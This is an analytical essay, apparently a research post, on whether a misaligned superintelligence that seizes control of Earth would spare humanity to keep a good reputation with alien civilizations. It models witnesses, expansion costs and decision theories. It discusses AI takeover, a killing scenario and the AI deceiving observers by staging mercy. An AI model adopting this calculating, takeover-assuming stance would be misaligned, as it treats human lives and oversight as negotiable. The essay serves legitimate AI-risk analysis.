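A frontier witness has expanded and held its territory, unlike young, planet-bound civilizations such as present-day humanity. If one human-stage civilization in 100,000 expands, an AI in a crowded universe has about eleven expanding neighbours, while quiet civilizations arose in perhaps 100,000 places within its own territory. The neighbours are therefore a small minority of civilizations, and their values may be atypical.

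*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* describes two ways this could happen. Civilizations whose values favour settlement take more space than others. Within each civilization, the groups keenest to expand also gain the most resources and descendants, so its values drift toward theirs. Hanson similarly suggested in 1998 that colonists far out on an expanding wave would come to value whatever kept them at its leading edge. The drift within a civilization stops if the civilization fixes its values early, as an AI might by giving every probe the same goals.

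A faction that settles new galaxies as fast as it can gets ahead of one that settles them only when it thinks this is safe. If cautious people join the fast faction to restrain it, they slow it down and lose influence. Competition of this kind could easily eliminate a slight concern for weaker species, because acting on that concern takes resources and does nothing to speed up expansion.

But a civilization with almost any goal has reason to settle space first and pursue its other values later. Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that agents who want to fill the universe with rich, happy lives would expand nearly as fast as agents who want only to expand. One commenter on the thesis adds that if even mildly expansionist civilizations can travel at close to the speed of light, extreme ones gain little over them. Another thinks selection between civilizations is extremely weak and selection within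 them is fairly weak.

Rough calculations support these doubts. The smallest territories in Hanson's revised estimates have a radius of about 230 million light-years. A civilization of that size would have lost only about 0.6% of its territory if it had spent a million years debating whether expansion was right while all its neighbours immediately set out at 0.9c. Haste also matters little within a civilization. Suppose one group of colonists stops for 9,000 years at each galaxy and another for 10,000. After travelling a billion light-years in hops of three million, the quicker group is only about a tenth of a hop ahead, so the distances between galaxies affect who arrives first much more than the length of the stops does.

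Selection therefore strongly favors civilizations that expand, but probably depends only weakly on their other values. A civilization that considers expansion wrong won't be on the frontier, but one that expands to protect weaker species might be.

### Neighbours that displaced their own makers

Some frontier witnesses may be AIs that took control from the species that built them. The number of such AIs depends on how often aliens solve the alignment problem, which means building an AI that shares its makers' goals. Some researchers who are pessimistic about humanity's chances still expect most technologically advanced species to succeed. They point out that other species may be smarter than humans or better at coordinating, and that a species with a hive mind wouldn't need to rush. They guess that one such species in three accidentally destroys itself with a misaligned AI, but admit they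 have little argument for this beyond a general sense that the problem is "hard but not that hard".

Misaligned AIs could make up more than a third of the civilizations on the frontier, because an evolved species may stay at home, while an AI with an open-ended goal can always use more resources. If misaligned AIs are twice as likely to expand as other civilizations, they make up half of all expanders. If they are ten times as likely, they make up five-sixths, and an AI with eleven neighbours should expect only about two that did not displace their makers. If the neighbours' histories are independent, there is a 13% chance that it has none. But the histories may well be related, because if alignment is harder than these researchers think, it is probably harder for everyone.

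*Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* argues for mercy partly on the grounds that an AI can't rule out meeting an alien AI that is still loyal to its makers and might punish it for killing humanity. But an alien AI loyal to its own makers has no obvious reason to care about anyone else's. It would share its makers' goals, which may not include human welfare. The researchers who are optimistic about alien alignment guess that many aliens would trade with humans grudgingly and would kill them if humans were weaker, and that a smaller fraction would be friendly.

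Humans also don't seem to believe that created beings owe loyalty to their creators. One critic of the reputational argument notes that when a created species overthrows its creators in fiction, people usually take sides according to how the two treated each other. Almost nobody objects that humans have abandoned the "goals" of the evolution that produced them. A witness that thought this way would want to know whether humans had mistreated the AI before condemning it for killing them.

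### Caring about humans in particular

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* is more optimistic, suggesting that aliens might compensate the AI for keeping humans alive and that this could work even if only a tiny fraction of them were willing to do so. In a published reply, a reader estimates a 5–10% chance that aliens would give the AI a reason to keep humans alive, through either ordinary trade with aliens it expects to meet or acausal trade with aliens it never contacts. The reader argues that general kindness would not be enough, because an alien who wants happy beings to exist could be satisfied with a trillion of them somewhere else. The alien would have to mind the absence of humans specifically.

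Selection for expansion probably strengthens this objection. A civilization that wants as many happy minds as possible has a strong reason to settle every galaxy, since it can pursue that goal in any of them, while an attachment to one species on one planet gives no such reason. The objection is weaker against aliens who value variety. The researchers who are optimistic about alien alignment think humanity would prefer a universe with strange neighbours to one it had to itself, even if that meant having less territory. Aliens with the same preference might regret the loss of humanity because no other species has its history.

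Even a witness that cared might not care very much. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* compares humans to honey bees, which have been useful to people but have had no influence on how people settle disputes with each other. It also mentions Australia's objections to Japanese whaling and to the treatment of its exported cattle in Indonesian slaughterhouses. These objections are a small part of Australia's relations with either country.

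A witness that treats humanity's fate only as evidence about the AI doesn't need to like humans, so the reader's estimate is less relevant to it. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all expanding AIs keep their agreements even when they could safely break them. Nine in ten of these reliable AIs spare their makers, and so do six in ten of the unreliable ones, because sparing them takes so little. A witness that learns that an AI spared its makers should raise its confidence that the AI is reliable from 50% to 60%. If it learns that the AI killed them, its confidence should fall to 20%. An AI could therefore lose much more trust by killing its makers than it would gain by sparing them.

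How much the remaining witnesses would care about humanity's treatment depends on whether reliable AIs are more likely to spare their makers. An AI could keep every agreement with its equals and still kill a species that had nothing to offer. A neighbour that killed its own makers and has since honoured its treaties would know this from its own history, and might learn nothing about another AI's reliability from humanity's fate. The more neighbours there are of this kind, the less the expanding AI loses by killing humans.

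### Shared norms and cooperation

Powerful civilizations might still protect weaker ones under a shared policy. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more powerful beings whose preferences and agreements prevail on the largest scale. Its members might include civilizations spanning galaxies, superintelligent AIs, the owners of simulations, or gods. If they have shared norms, a new superintelligence could have moral and prudential reasons to respect them. A misaligned AI might ignore the moral reasons, but it would care about the prudential ones if other powers treated it better or worse depending on its behavior.

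Bostrom suggests several ways such norms could arise. Advanced civilizations might come to want similar things as they mature. Neighbours might develop rules by dealing with each other, as humans do. Civilizations that never meet could each predict what the others would do and adjust their behaviour. A member could also care about what happens in places it doesn't control because another member cares about them and will respond.

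The AI's expansion can't preempt members outside our universe, such as the owners of a simulation, and competition for galaxies here would not have shaped their values. The AI could preempt members within its reach, and that competition may have shaped their values. Bostrom allows that cosmic norms might reflect members' preferences in proportion to their power or resources. In that case, the largest expanders would have the most influence over the norms, and planet-bound species almost none.

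It is also unclear whether the norms would cover a species that built an AI. Bostrom thinks the host would probably care more about how cooperative a new AI is than about its exact goals. An AI content with a modest share of resources would be easier to live with than one that always wanted more. Killing humanity might suggest that an AI is uncooperative, but he doesn't propose a norm against it.

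*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a 2026 essay, argues that Bostrom's idea depends on poorly supported assumptions about what would motivate superintelligent AIs, whether aliens would be rational and want to expand, and whether such different minds would come to think alike. It puts the assumptions in a sequence of six, the last being that a superintelligence could discover what the host wants. If each assumption had an 80% chance of holding given the earlier ones, the chance that all six hold would be about 26%. An AI would then also need to assume a norm that protects its makers.

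Present-day AI provides a little indirect evidence. *ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI* describes tests in which language models chose among three answers to scenarios about priorities such as human welfare and the preferences of the cosmic host. Almost all the models ranked the host last; Google's Gemini was the exception. Companies train these models to help people, so the result is weak evidence about a misaligned superintelligence, but it gives no sign that AI systems converge on deferring to the host.

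Adam Ford expects mature civilizations to converge on cooperation, which goes further than sharing rules. Carl Sagan and William Newman similarly argued in 1983 that aggressive civilizations don't survive long after they develop apocalyptic weapons, so any civilization old enough to colonize the galaxy would have learned to live with others. Such selection would favour gentler witnesses, but it works only on a society whose members have to get along. An AI that takes over its planet has removed its rivals and can avoid destroying itself without learning to respect anyone.

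Expanders have a good reason to cooperate with each other. By the time they meet, they may have similar technology and no easy way to destroy a rival spread over many galaxies, so trade would usually be better than a long war. Some philosophers argue that civilizations that seek coexistence will end up with more space than those that try to monopolize it, because both sides can gain from sharing. But these arguments concern peers, and a civilization could learn to cooperate with every equal it met without extending the same treatment to a species that couldn't fight back.

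Cooperation among equals would still help humanity if even one civilization cared about weak species. That civilization could pay its neighbours to protect them, as people pay landowners to leave a forest standing. The neighbours would only have to care about the payment, so a minority of caring civilizations could influence the rest. The AI would have to be able to predict the offer, because it decides whether to kill humanity long before it meets anyone who might pay.

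### Witnesses that prefer ruthlessness

An AI also has to consider that some witnesses might prefer it to have killed humanity. Bostrom describes a case in which nearly all alignment failures, on every planet, produce AIs with the same goal. A host made up mostly of such AIs would welcome another one, because it would work toward their goal. If alignment failures instead produce AIs with different goals that all require a lot of resources, Bostrom thinks the host may prefer that humans solve alignment, because a new misaligned AI would be one more competitor.

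Neither sharing the new AI's goal nor competing with it gives a witness a reason to want humans dead. If they share a goal, the witness can welcome the AI whether or not humans survive. If they compete, the witness gains more from a neighbour that keeps agreements than from one that breaks them, however ruthless the witness itself is. Humans could make the AI a less predictable partner by influencing its decisions, but the AI could avoid that by keeping them alive without giving them any power.

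A reputation for ruthlessness might also deter attacks, but killing humanity would be a poor way to earn one. It would show only that the AI was willing to destroy something that couldn't hurt it, while a rival would want to know whether the AI would fight when fighting meant heavy losses.

*Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* raises a different possibility based on evidential decision theory, under which an agent chooses the action it would be most pleased to learn it had taken. If an AI following this theory believed that ruthless, efficient AIs tend to survive, it might kill humanity because doing so would be evidence that it was one of them. But it could equally conclude that restrained AIs tend to survive, which would give it the same kind of reason to spare humanity.

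If witnesses that reward mercy and witnesses that reward ruthlessness were equally common and offered equal rewards, their incentives would cancel out, and the number of witnesses the AI had removed would make no difference. Witnesses that reward ruthlessness seem less likely, because reasons for that preference are harder to find. If the AI were unsure which kind it would meet, it would have a reason to wait, because killing humanity is irreversible.

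### Telling witnesses what to reward

*Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI by cooperating with aliens* proposes that humanity try to influence its witnesses in advance. Humanity would broadcast what it knows about alignment, along with a promise about how a future human civilization with an aligned AI would treat other expanding AIs. That civilization would share the universe with an AI that was aligned with its makers, if those makers had made the same promise. It would act against any misaligned AI, and against aligned ones whose makers had heard the promise and declined to join. Acting against an AI could mean going to war with it or filling space with things it particularly dislikes.

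Under the proposal, other AIs should follow their own makers' values, because they wouldn't know what humans value and their makers would resent an order to serve humanity. Those who declined to join would be punished, because they would otherwise be protected without contributing. If enough civilizations joined, a misaligned AI on Earth would expect to meet some of them and might change its own goals to be more favourable to humans.

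The proposal also roughly estimates how much the AI would give up, assuming that an expander's resources grow with the cube of its age and that its chance of winning a war is proportional to its resources. An opponent half as old as the AI would then have about an 11% chance of winning, so the AI might give up as much as 11% of its resources to avoid the war. An opponent a tenth as old would have only a 0.1% chance. Most of the pressure would therefore come from civilizations about as old as the AI or older, which would have had little use for humanity's lessons on alignment.

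Commenters objected that some aliens might be unable to broadcast a promise or build it into their AI, and that trying to add it could make the AI less safe. They also argued that a misaligned alien AI already expanding toward Earth might have been willing to compromise, but the message would tell it that humans intended to fight. One commenter regards the scheme as a threat and thinks a rational agent should ignore threats, because responding to them invites more. The proposal's author accepted the objection about an approaching alien AI and changed the rule so that a reasonable attempt to join would be enough.

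*Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* proposes asking aliens to favour AIs that treated their creators well. Because it relies on reward, while the other proposal relies mainly on punishment, it avoids most of the objection about threats. Critics reply that a civilization advanced enough to hear the message would probably have or be an AI, and would gain little from the warning. Others worry that the message could give a less advanced civilization the idea of building AI, or make an AI on Earth expand sooner. The post concedes that if humans later build an aligned AI, aliens might distrust everything that AI sends them.

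Defenders of the broadcast mainly want the AI on Earth to wonder who has heard it, and the post suggests the message would also end up in the AI's training data. But the AI could estimate the broadcast's range. *Mitigating the damage from unaligned ASI by cooperating with aliens* concedes that, with present technology, radio signals from Earth are readable only within a few hundred light-years. An AI expanding at 0.9c would reach a listener 300 light-years away about 33 years after light from the takeover did. The civilizations most likely to hear the message are therefore among the first the AI would overrun.

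Both proposals also contain a promise that humanity could keep only if it avoided a takeover. If a misaligned AI took control of Earth, no human civilization would be left to reward anyone else's AI, so a witness that expected something in return would have no reason to follow the rule. A witness that reasoned acausally might follow it anyway, hoping that civilizations elsewhere would do the same for its own makers, but it could reason that way without hearing from Earth.

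### Preemption as an offence

An AI that spared humanity would still have kept many other civilizations from existing. By the earlier estimate, its expansion through a crowded universe could prevent up to 86,000 human-stage civilizations if one in 100,000 expands. A witness that would object to the killing of humans might object to this too.

An obvious reply is that a witness that expands has preempted others too. A frontier civilization that treated preemption as unforgivable would have to condemn itself and all its neighbours, and would have nobody left to trade with. Expanders are more likely to accept preemption as normal and argue about how much space each may take. Bostrom suggests that cosmic norms might let each member use part of the resources it controls for its own purposes, with the wider community deciding how large that part is. An AI could break such a norm by taking too much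 for itself, whether or not it had spared its makers.

A witness might also distinguish between preventing a civilization from arising and destroying one that already exists. It could then excuse the first and still judge the AI by how it treated the quiet civilizations it overran. Their treatment could be much more informative than humanity's, because there might be thousands of them, some would have lived close to the frontier, and the AI would have dealt with them much more recently. If the AI had spared humans and killed all the others, the witness could reasonably conclude that it was keeping humans for show. To look merciful, the AI would have to spare weak species wherever it found them.

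Some expanders may be able to condemn preemption without hypocrisy. The philosophers who argue that coexistence is a successful strategy suggest that fast-expanding civilizations might leave space mostly unchanged and let new civilizations arise there, perhaps because newcomers could contribute useful ideas. Such an expander might consider the AI's treatment of its territory much worse than anything the AI did on Earth. We have no evidence that such expanders exist, and they would face the same difficulty as Vinding's silent rulers, because every colony would have to leave most of its resources unused.

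Quiet civilizations could condemn preemption with the clearest conscience, but they have the least power to punish it.

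## How a smaller set of witnesses changes the AI's reason to spare humanity

An AI that cares only about its own goals has a reputational reason to spare humanity if it expects to gain more from witnesses than it gives up by leaving people alive. If gains and losses are both shares of its long-run resources, the condition is

(1 − exp(−N × p_learn × p_care)) × stake > cost.

- **N** is the expected number of witnesses that can affect the AI, for example by trading with it, shutting it out of agreements or fighting it. It can be less than one. If N is 0.01, the AI has about a 1% chance of meeting anyone.
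- **p_learn** is the chance that a given witness finds out what happened to humanity and trusts what it finds.
- **p_care** is the chance that a witness that knows would treat the AI better for having spared people.
- **stake** is the share of the AI's resources that depends on such a response.
- **cost** is the share that the AI gives up by sparing people.

If witnesses arise and act independently, an average of N × p_learn × p_care of them both learn and care. The exponential is the chance that none do, and the bracket is the chance that at least one responds. The formula assumes that one response puts the whole stake at risk, so further responses add nothing. When the chance of a response is small, it roughly equals N × p_learn × p_care, so halving the number of witnesses roughly halves the benefit.

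The number of witnesses matters because most may not care about humans. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, a 2023 post by Nate Soares, one reader suggests that if there are many aliens, some could care even if the average one does not. If the AI's colonization removes most of its potential witnesses, it is less likely that any of those left will care.

### What leaving people alive would cost

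Soares argues in his post that an AI with no concern for humans would kill them for resources. Burning the biosphere would give it energy for faster growth, and if it enclosed the Sun, Earth would freeze. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that Soares should estimate how much the AI would gain. Christiano guesses between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources.

Christiano's main reason is that an AI would mostly lose time by sparing humanity. An AI that developed as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, and he guesses that keeping Earth livable would delay it by closer to a month than a year. He considers the energy in the biosphere negligible compared with this delay. He also notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more on causes such as protecting the environment, so even a very weak motive could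 be enough for an AI to spare humanity.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research made a similar estimate in 2025. He thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He puts the resources needed at well under one billionth of the AI's total. The AI might keep people alive by moving them into shelters while it boiled the oceans. Preserving Earth's environment would take more resources, though he still expects less than a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads, which are computer emulations of scanned brains, might take about a trillionth.

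Ord calculates that the affectable universe loses about one part in five billion of its volume each year, which provides a check on these figures. An AI with no rivals would lose about that share of its eventual territory by waiting a year. In a crowded universe, it would lose a larger share because rivals take some of the space and each territory is smaller to begin with. The table compares the two cases, using the smallest territories in Hanson's revised estimates for the crowded one.

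| Delay | Share lost with no rivals | Share lost in a small territory between rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5 × 10⁻¹³ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 1 month | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1 year | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 5 years | 1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |

In either case, a month's delay loses the AI less than a billionth of what it could otherwise obtain, so the arithmetic supports both estimates if the delay is that short. Christiano and Greenblatt have no direct evidence for the length of the delay, which depends on how the AI's industry develops.

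A billionth of the affectable universe is still about 20 galaxies, and an AI that was only slightly fond of humans might prefer the galaxies. This is a good objection to the hope that an AI would spare people out of mild kindness. It has less force against the reputational reason, because the AI would be giving up some galaxies to protect others. If 1% of the affectable universe were at stake, it would be giving up 20 galaxies to protect 200 million.

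### Soares's reply and the danger of a rival AI

Soares replied that he hadn't thought much about these costs, and that he meant his post to cover only an AI that is completely indifferent to humans. He considers it plausible that an AI would save people's brain states and sell them to aliens, and he doesn't rule out a small future for humanity on an asteroid turned into a computer. He regards these possibilities as minor compared with losing the rest of the universe.

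The two disagree more sharply about conflict between AIs. Christiano thinks such a conflict is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, because an AI that moves a few days faster than its rival might gain a much larger share of the resources. Soares expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage, which would keep any struggle over resources short. An AI without competitors on Earth would lose about a trillionth of the resources it could have had by delaying two days. If the same delay reduced its share from 51% to 50% in a race with another AI, it would lose about 2%, and the prospect of better relations with aliens would be unlikely to make up for that.

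Soares's post also gives a reason for killing humans that is unrelated to their resources. People who have just built one superintelligence might build another that could threaten the first. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than monitoring people who were trying to evade the monitors.

A commenter answers that the AI could assign several superintelligent police to each person. Running them would take little energy compared with what people need to live, and far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources. Another commenter suggests that the AI could take away humanity's computer chips. These answers are convincing for an AI that has secure control of Earth, but a weaker AI still trying to take over might not be able to spare any police.

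Greenblatt similarly thinks a very small motive could prevent deaths that would otherwise be a side effect of industrial growth, but probably wouldn't stop an AI from killing people to win or keep power. If an AI takes over, he expects about half of all people to die and estimates a 25% chance of human extinction. He attributes 15 of those 25 percentage points to industrial expansion.

John Clark Levin disagrees with this picture because he expects people to fight back rather than die passively as factories spread. He expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. If he is right, the AI would often have to decide while people were still resisting, when it would give up the most by sparing them. If killing everyone raised the AI's chance of keeping power by even one in 10,000, sparing them would mean giving up about 10⁻⁴ of its expected resources, which is 100,000 times the billionth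 in the other estimates.

### A worked example

Suppose p_learn, p_care and the stake are all 0.01 and the cost is 10⁻⁹. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. The table shows the result for four values of N.

| Expected witnesses (N) | Chance that at least one responds | Expected benefit | Benefit divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 in 670 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | about 15,000 |
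| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁶ | about 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in a million | 10⁻⁸ | about 10 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 10 million | 10⁻⁹ | about 1 |

If expanders all started at the same time and have filled the universe, each has roughly fifteen neighbours. With a more realistic eleven neighbours, the benefit of sparing humanity is still 11,000 times what the AI gives up. The bottom rows describe a nearly empty universe. At an expansion speed of 0.9c, N would be 0.01 with one rival per 26 observable universes, and 0.001 with one per 260.

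The result for a crowded universe does not depend on the exact inputs. With 15 witnesses, p_learn, p_care and the stake could each fall from 0.01 to 0.0004, and the AI would still roughly break even. If sparing humanity only delayed the AI by a month and it had no rivals, its loss would be about 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹. With the three inputs at 0.01, it would then break even at an N of about 0.00002.

The AI could also have reason to spare humanity even if it thought witnesses were unlikely. If it saw a 1 in 15,000 chance of 15 witnesses and otherwise expected none, the benefit of sparing humanity would about equal what it gives up. Its method of reasoning about observers therefore matters less than one might expect. Cook's least favourable result under the Self-Sampling Assumption left an 8% chance that other expanders ever appear in a region the size of the observable universe. Even if only one appeared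 in that case, N, the number of witnesses, would average about 0.02, and the benefit would still be 20 times the loss.

The formula's assumption that witnesses are independent is more doubtful. Perhaps all advanced civilizations can read an AI's history or none can, and perhaps they all follow a norm that protects makers or none do. If the witnesses' knowledge and motives were perfectly correlated, the chance of a response could not exceed 1 in 10,000, however many witnesses there were. With 15 witnesses, the benefit of sparing humanity would fall from 15,000 times what the AI gives up to 1,000 times. Losing a few witnesses would then hardly weaken the AI's reason to spare humanity, because a single witness would provide nearly the same benefit.

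### When losing witnesses changes the decision

An AI that expands at 0.9c without rivals preempts about 73% of the latecomers in its light sphere. If all its potential witnesses were latecomers that could affect it, the benefit of sparing humanity would fall to 27% of its full value. This changes the decision only if the full benefit is between one and 3.7 times what the AI gives up by sparing humanity. At 0.99c, the upper limit is 34 times.

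These ranges are narrow compared with the uncertainty in the inputs. If an outsider thought the benefit was equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude from a millionth of the cost to a million times the cost, the chance that preemption changed the AI's decision would be about 5% at 0.9c and 13% at 0.99c. Both figures are high estimates, because they are calculated as if no witness were older than the takeover.

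With the example's inputs, if preemption reduced N from 0.003 to 0.0008, the benefit would fall from three times the cost to four-fifths of it, and the AI would no longer have a sufficient reputational reason to spare anyone. If preemption reduced N from 55 to 15 instead, the benefit would fall by about the same proportion but remain 15,000 times the cost.

An AI rarely loses that many powerful witnesses, because an average AI's expansion prevents less than one other expander from arising. In a crowded universe, the AI might therefore have eleven powerful witnesses instead of nearly twelve, which would reduce the benefit by less than a tenth.

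In a nearly empty universe, expansion can even strengthen the AI's reason to spare humanity. If the AI stayed at home, a rival that started at the same time and expanded at 0.9c could reach it only from within 14.9 billion light-years. If both expand, they can meet from twice as far apart, so the AI can expect eight times as many contacts. With one rival per hundred observable universes, expansion raises N from about 0.0003 to 0.0026. If the stake and the AI's loss from sparing humanity stayed the same, the benefit would rise from a third of that loss to 2.6 times that loss. Planning to expand would therefore give the AI enough reputational reason to spare humanity, which it would lack if it planned to stay at home.

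Quiet civilizations account for most of the lost witnesses but have little effect on the sum. Suppose the AI's expansion prevented 86,000 of them from arising in a territory of 100,000 galaxies, and each could have punished the AI only by denying it one star. With the same values of p_learn and p_care, about nine would have acted, and the AI would have lost roughly 10⁻¹⁵ of its resources. That is about a millionth of what the AI gives up to spare humanity in the example. These civilizations would matter much more if they could share what they knew with a powerful neighbour or eventually become powerful themselves.

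Preemption also affects how much danger the AI can accept from living humans. If a rival AI built by humans would take everything, the AI could justify a risk of up to about one in 67,000 with 15 witnesses. If N were 0.01, the limit would fall to one in 100 million, so the AI would have to guard people much more carefully or kill them.

### Small probabilities that point the other way

The example assumes that no witness would reward the AI for killing people. To allow for such witnesses, p_care can stand for the chance that a witness rewards mercy minus the chance that it rewards killing, provided the stakes are equal. If these chances were 1% and 0.9%, p_care would fall to 0.1%. With 15 witnesses, the benefit would still be 1,500 times what the AI gives up by sparing people, but with an N of 0.01 the two would only be equal.

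If witnesses were more likely to reward killing humanity than sparing it, each additional witness would strengthen the AI's reason to kill. Preemption would then help humanity by reducing the number of witnesses that wanted people dead. The AI would need a fairly good idea of alien motives to know which case it was in.

Greenblatt mentions one reason a witness might reward killing, which is that it might want the AI to harm people as part of a threat against someone who cares about them. He notes that the outcome would probably be worse than death. Such threats would gain more if more witnesses cared about humans, so a large p_care also has a downside for humanity.

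An AI might also ignore tiny probabilities altogether. An agent that acts on all of them can be exploited by anyone who promises a large enough reward, so a rule of ignoring chances below, say, one in 100,000 has some appeal. In the example, an AI with that rule would still take 15 witnesses into account, but it would ignore an N of 0.01, even though the expected benefit is ten times what the AI would give up. Losing witnesses could therefore change its decision suddenly, even where the formula still clearly favours sparing people.

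A more ordinary problem, Greenblatt writes, is that the AI might agree that sparing humans was worth the small sacrifice and never get around to it. Human organizations are bad at pursuing very small goals unrelated to their main work, but he thinks a superintelligence managing a huge industrial expansion might be better able to pursue them. He gives a 70% chance that an AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive and that this motive is enough to prevent mass death from industrial expansion. That figure covers kindness as well as trade, so it would be too high an estimate for reputation alone.

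### An impatient AI

The test gives a share of resources the same value no matter when the AI gains or loses it. But Hanson's revised estimates put a meeting with another expander between 200 million and 2 billion years away, and an impatient AI might not care about anything so distant. Christiano and Greenblatt both list impatience as one reason an AI might refuse even a short delay.

In Greenblatt's example, a month's delay makes the AI lose much more than one part in a million of the value it could get. If the loss is exactly one part in a million and the AI discounts the future at a constant rate, a reward's value to it halves for every 58,000 years it has to wait. Over 200 million years, the value halves about 3,500 times, so no number of frontier witnesses would influence the AI.

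A more patient AI, for which a month's delay reduces an outcome's value by one part in a billion, would halve that value for every 58 million years of delay. If we treat the stake as a single loss at the moment of contact, a loss 200 million years away keeps about 9% of its weight. With 15 witnesses, the benefit of sparing humanity would still be about 1,400 times what the AI gives up. If contact were 2 billion years away, the loss would keep less than a ten-billionth of its weight, and the benefit would be far smaller than what the AI gives up.

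Impatience can therefore weaken the AI's reason to spare humanity much more than preemption can. Preempting 73% of all witnesses reduces the expected benefit by slightly less than halving it twice would. An impatient AI would give more weight to any observers close to Earth, such as old probes hidden in the solar system, because they might respond within years or centuries.

However, an AI impatient enough to ignore the frontier has little reason to go there. Reaching Andromeda at 0.9c takes nearly 2.8 million years, so an AI that halves the value it places on the future every 58,000 years would halve Andromeda's value about 48 times. Such an AI might settle only nearby stars and so preempt very few civilizations. Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs would have less to gain from a takeover and would be more willing to accept deals from humans. The AIs that take over and settle other galaxies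 are therefore likely to be fairly patient, although competition among several AIs might force them to expand quickly whatever their preferences.

### Witnesses that can never affect the AI

N excludes civilizations that can see the takeover but never reach any part of the AI, and those too far away to see it. These civilizations might still give the AI a reason to spare humanity, depending partly on its decision theory, the rule it uses to choose between actions.

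Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its action would cause. A witness that can't reach the AI would therefore matter only if the AI cared about what happens outside its own territory. The AI's choice affects the light that leaves Earth, and a distant civilization that saw the light could respond in its own galaxy. If the AI wanted as many paperclips as possible anywhere in the universe, that civilization could reward it by making some. The reward would be an effect of the AI's choice, even though the AI would never find out.

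The distant civilization would need a reason to make the paperclips. By the time the civilization saw the light, nothing it did could change the AI's choice. If it also followed causal decision theory, it would keep its resources unless it had committed earlier to making the paperclips or simply enjoyed rewarding mercy.

Evidential decision theory, which favours the action that would be the best news, can give weight to civilizations that exchange no signals with the AI. If other AIs and their neighbours reason in similar ways, an AI's choice to spare humanity is evidence about what they probably do. For example, it might be evidence that aliens make paperclips on behalf of distant AIs that treat their makers well.

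Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its reasoning everywhere that reasoning occurs. If a civilization that can never have contact with the AI can still predict it by modelling how it thinks, the prediction depends on the AI's reasoning. The AI then has a reason to be the kind of agent that the civilization would reward.

Evidential and functional decision theory can disagree when there is only a correlation between the AI's mercy and the aliens' generosity. Suppose the conditions that produce merciful AIs also tend to produce generous aliens, but the aliens never model any AI. An AI using evidential decision theory could treat its own mercy as evidence that the aliens are generous. An AI using functional decision theory would give the correlation no weight, because the aliens' generosity doesn't depend on its reasoning.

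| Witness | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can affect the AI | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Can see Earth but never affect the AI | Counts if it would respond in a way the AI values | Counts on the same condition | Counts on the same condition |
| Can neither see Earth nor affect the AI | Doesn't count | Counts if the AI's choice is evidence about what it does | Counts if what it does depends on the AI's reasoning |

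If civilizations the AI can never reach count as witnesses, its own expansion may remove only a tiny fraction of them, since the universe could extend far beyond the region the AI can affect. But an AI that treats its choices as evidence about similar AIs should expect them to expand too, and each would prevent other civilizations from arising in its own region. The fraction of witnesses lost would then be similar everywhere, though the number remaining could still be enormous.

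It is much less certain that any of these civilizations would reward the AI. One that can't see Earth has to work out which AIs exist and what they want, and it may have to divide its reward among a great many possible AIs. If 30 yes-or-no questions about the AI remained open and every combination of answers were equally likely, each possible AI would get about a billionth of the reward. Civilizations that can see Earth have an advantage because they can use its light to answer some of the questions.

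Christiano thinks cooperation between distant agents whose reasoning is correlated could be enough to make an AI care a tiny bit about anything that matters greatly to an evolved civilization. Soares says this idea has seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has looked at it closely. Greenblatt is more hopeful about trade with aliens, but notes that the AI would have to care about at least one of the ways it could work, and that this isn't obvious.

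## What the AI could do instead of sparing humanity, and when its reason might lapse

Sparing humanity is one way to satisfy witnesses, but the AI has a reason to choose it only if no option that uses fewer resources works as well. It could store people as data or keep only a few alive. It could also expand faster, so that fewer civilizations ever arise to ask what happened to humanity.

### Copies instead of people

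The most obvious substitute for living people is stored brain states, which Soares thinks an AI might sell to aliens. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he imagines the buyers keeping people in a kind of zoo. He lists restoration by aliens among several "exotic afterlives", but still calls what happens before that death.

In AI 2027, a forecasting scenario, an AI called Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030, and its robots scan the victims' brains "for future study or revival". The scenario gives theoretical grounds for expecting no aliens within about fifty million light-years of the galaxy, so Consensus-1 has no known trading partner for the scans. It keeps them anyway, which makes sense if storing them takes almost no resources.

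Greenblatt had estimated that uploading people would reduce the resources an AI needs to support them by somewhere between nothing and a factor of a thousand. In 2025, a reader called this saving implausibly small, because the AI could keep uploads "on ice" and run them only if someone paid, instead of supporting people for endless generations. Greenblatt replied that upkeep hardly matters, since even an entire star would be far less than 10⁻²⁰ of the AI's eventual resources. The AI's main loss would be the initial delay while it rounded people up, which it would have to do whether it then sheltered or scanned them.

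The reader came to agree that the initial delay was the main question, but objected that a buyer who insisted on living people would probably also care how well they lived, and that many people might prefer a comfortable simulation to a bare shelter. So the AI would keep people physically alive only if its buyers wanted something oddly specific.

This objection holds for buyers who want human company or culture. They could revive a stored person themselves, and might prefer a copy because it is easier to transport. The objection is weaker for a witness that treats humanity's fate as evidence about the AI. Such a witness would learn from the scans that the AI had killed its makers and kept the data. The AI might revive people and claim they had never died, but that would again be staging evidence.

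The number of witnesses affects how good a substitute has to be. Say that storage secures a share *f* of the benefit the AI would get from sparing people. The AI does better by sparing them if

benefit × (1 − f) > cost of sparing − cost of storage.

An AI that expects few witnesses may still have a reason to keep something of humanity, but scans may be enough. With the inputs from the earlier worked example, and Redwood Research's figures of a billionth for sparing people and a trillionth for uploads, an AI that expects 15 witnesses should choose storage only if it is at least 99.993% as good as sparing people. If the AI expects 0.01 witnesses, storage only has to be 90% as good.

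### A small remnant

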